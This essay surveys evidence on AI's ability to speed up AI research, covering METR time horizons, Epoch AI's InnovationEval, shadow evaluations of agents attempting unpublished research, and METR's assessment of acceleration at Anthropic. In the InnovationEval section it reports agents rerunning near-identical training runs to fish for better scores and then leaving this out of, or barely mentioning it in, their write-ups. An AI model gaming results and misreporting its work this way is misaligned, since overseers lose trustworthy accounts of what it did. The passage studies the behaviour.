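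The growth rate is more reliable than any one model's horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons while allowing for errors in the human times. Errors as large as the differences between people could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every recalculation. For example, if every human time were twice too long, every horizon would also be twice too long, and the doubling time would stay the same. The doubling time could be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check.

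Progress may be uneven even if an AI's time horizon doubles at a steady rate. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks lasting between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, while longer ones get steadily harder. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

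The mix of tasks is a separate concern. *How to game the METR plot* counted only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered most for the leading models at the time, and most of them were cybersecurity contests or machine-learning engineering. AI companies deliberately train their models to do both, so the horizon may grow faster than the models' ability to do work that companies can't train them for as directly.

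### METR's longer and more open-ended tasks

METR had warned since May 2026 that its time-horizon estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published new results for public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. Some abilities were still improving exponentially. On the original chart, the time horizon had doubled every four months.

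The models did worse on tasks that require judgment. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing evaluations is close to what METR's own researchers do, and to a part of AI research that benchmarks usually leave out, deciding what is worth measuring. No program can check such work, so the result depends on the opinion of METR's staff. But they are well qualified to judge, and a complete lack of useful designs is harder to attribute to taste than a middling grade would be.

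Measurement is getting harder, partly because someone has to grade the results of such tasks by hand. Long tasks are also expensive because METR normally pays skilled people to complete a task in order to place it on its scale. At the hourly rate METR paid for RE-Bench, one attempt at a 100-hour task would cost about $23,000, and two attempts at each of 31 such tasks would cost about $1.4 million. Models may also improve faster than METR can build tasks. Opus 4.6 succeeded at least sometimes on 14 of 19 tasks longer than eight hours, and reliably on four, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, an essay by a METR employee. The essay predicts that the evaluation team might struggle to create software tasks that could measure the best agents through the end of 2026.

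### One research problem and 3,000 GPU-hours

Another approach is to study a single research project in depth. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the first results of InnovationEval, a test built by the research institute Epoch AI. The agent has to find a method that improves performance as much as one from a recent paper it has never seen. That paper introduced Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a way of post-training a language model in which the model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

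Epoch AI asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a post-training method that would beat a strong existing one. Each agent had 3,000 GPU-hours, enough for 125 full-length runs on MLE-bench, and no internet access. The agents had to come up with ideas, implement them, analyse the results and decide when to stop.

Fable 5's method did not improve performance. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, apparently by copying earlier methods, but it made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared the methods after similar training times and counted only improvements within the rules, Sol's achieved 15% of SDPO's gain.

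Both agents had also repeated almost identical training runs to get better scores by chance. With enough reruns, a method that has no effect can look like an improvement. Their logs show that they knew the reruns would inflate their scores, and Fable 5 described its own as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Epoch AI noticed the reruns because its researchers read the logs, which is practical for two submissions but hard for thousands.

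Newer models did not match SDPO either, although their training data probably included the paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score with an undisclosed partial reimplementation of SDPO. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several failed experiments. Fable 5 fell short of the original result even when given the full paper. These failures suggest that agents still have difficulty carrying out new ideas, as Garikaparthi and colleagues concluded from ResearchGym.

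SDPO is a demanding standard because it is a success that its inventors chose to publish. Most research ideas fail, and many competent researchers with the same starting point and 3,000 GPU-hours might also find nothing as good. The 15% shows how far the agent was from one good paper. Comparing the agent with a typical researcher would require results from people given the same task.

### Two unpublished papers

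InnovationEval still gives the agent a number to improve. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, removed that target as well. They chose two unpublished AI papers and asked each paper's authors to write down their main research questions. They then gave the questions to agents, with thousands of dollars of computing and model credits and six days. The original authors reviewed the resulting papers and rejected both. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation, because the agent shadows a real study. The agent can't have seen the answer in training or find it online, and the reviewers have spent months on the same question.

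The team spent more than a hundred hours reading the logs. The agents had proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but quickly rejected them based on poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious goals within the first day and never fundamentally changed course after that. The automatic reviews they ran on their own drafts raised many of the objections that the experts later made, but the agents responded mostly by adding caveats. Both agents stopped with more than half of their model credits unspent and hours left before the deadline.

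Some of these failures may come from the scaffold as much as from the model. A better scaffold might get an agent to use its budget, as AIDE kept GPT-4o working on MLE-bench. It is less obvious that a better scaffold would stop an agent from dropping a good idea after one bad experiment. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test improved scaffolds.

The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues also acknowledge that several members of their team are known for doubting that AI progress will become explosive, and that a study like this leaves researchers many choices. They recruited colleagues with other views, and report where the team disagreed. Some members think the agents lacked creativity, while others think the agents settled on an approach too early and couldn't use criticism.

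### What one detailed case can settle

Three failed projects are weak evidence of how often agents fail. An agent that succeeded on 63% of projects like these would still fail three in a row about 5% of the time. If we count only the two shadow evaluations, a success rate of 78% is hard to rule out. These figures assume that the projects are a random sample, which they are not.

A single case can still refute a claim that allows no exceptions. One ordinary project that agents can't do refutes the claim that they can already do everything an AI researcher does, provided that they had adequate time and tools and were not just unlucky. Likewise, if an agent's paper had impressed the original authors, it would have refuted the claim that agents are incapable of open-ended research, even if 19 other attempts had failed. The success rate would matter less than it does for an employee, because a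 company can run many attempts and keep the good ones, as long as someone can recognise them.

The logs give evidence about how an agent failed, which a pass-or-fail result does not. Dropping promising directions after weak tests is a weakness that other researchers can look for in other projects. It would be a reason to expect failure on many research questions, while a crash caused by a missing file would not. A benchmark with 75 short tasks gives a much better estimate of a success rate, but only for problems that someone has already defined and given a score. Adding more such tasks would not show whether an agent can choose a worthwhile problem.

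The results also fit the evidence from Meta, where agents improved a ranking model, but engineers had chosen the measure and stepped in when progress stalled. In the shadow evaluations, the agents had to do the engineers' work themselves and did it badly.

### Is AI already speeding up research at Anthropic?

METR has also tried to measure whether research has become faster, rather than what agents could do. A METR team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, studying internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use, and interviewing about 15 employees. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the team's conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

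The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single scale. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists the estimates.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed relative to the earlier rate |
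|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

No single task has much influence on such an index, but the trend since October 2025 depends on a small number of models. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the graph in several ways and found that a one-time jump with the larger Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, also fits. Some of the points may also be versions of the same underlying model, in which case they would not be fully independent, like related tasks in a benchmark.

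Even if the pace of progress has doubled, AI may not be the only cause. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, and thinks other factors contributed more in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration.

Anthropic's threshold of two lies well inside METR's interval. The public version of the August risk report said that the speed-up was "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that METR calculated from figures in the private version that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. The uncertainty is too large to distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds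 it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks that Anthropic has crossed it. Anthropic has said that it may do so imminently. A rule with an exact threshold needs a policy for cases where the interval includes the threshold, such as acting once the upper end passes it.

### The optimistic and the sceptical reading

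An optimistic view of AI's abilities is that agents already do a large part of AI research and will soon do the rest. Cotra argues that doubling the overall pace of progress requires speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Better models come from better algorithms and more computing power, so if only the algorithms improve faster, they must improve two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, progress grows with the square root of labour, so researchers must do four to nine times as much work. Cotra raises this to roughly ten times because the easiest discoveries are made first.

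Anthropic's staff report a similar figure, about twelve, but METR's earlier criticism of staff surveys applies here. The required factor also depends on the weights assumed for labour and experiments. If labour counted for only a third and experiments for two thirds, the factor would be between 8 and 27 before any allowance for harder discoveries.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that public models understate the trend because companies use stronger ones internally. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers METR's findings strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating. A doubling without an obvious shortage of computing power is evidence against such a shortage stopping progress early, but a shortage could still stop it later.

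Sceptics reply that the acceleration is mostly in work that a computer can check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warns that other abilities may not have sped up as much. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR-style horizons with figures from OpenAI and Google on tasks their own staff give to AI. At an 80% success rate, the METR-style horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam estimated those horizons from the models' scores on the Epoch index, so estimation error may explain part of the gap, but it is unlikely to explain all of a gap this large. Kwa and colleagues had already found that agents do worse on messier tasks.

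Kirgis and colleagues point to Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about speeding up part of a process. If a share s of the work becomes k times as fast, the whole becomes

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

times as fast. If agents did half of all research work a hundred times as fast and left the other half unchanged, research would go 1.98 times as fast. METR's estimate is therefore compatible with agents that are superb at experiments with a clear score and no help at all with the rest. Making them a thousand times as fast on the same half would raise the total only to 2.00.

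The two readings therefore agree fairly well about the present but differ about the future. The acceleration should level off if judgment remains a bottleneck, even as benchmark scores keep rising, but it should continue if agents take over more of that work. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check the strength of that finding.
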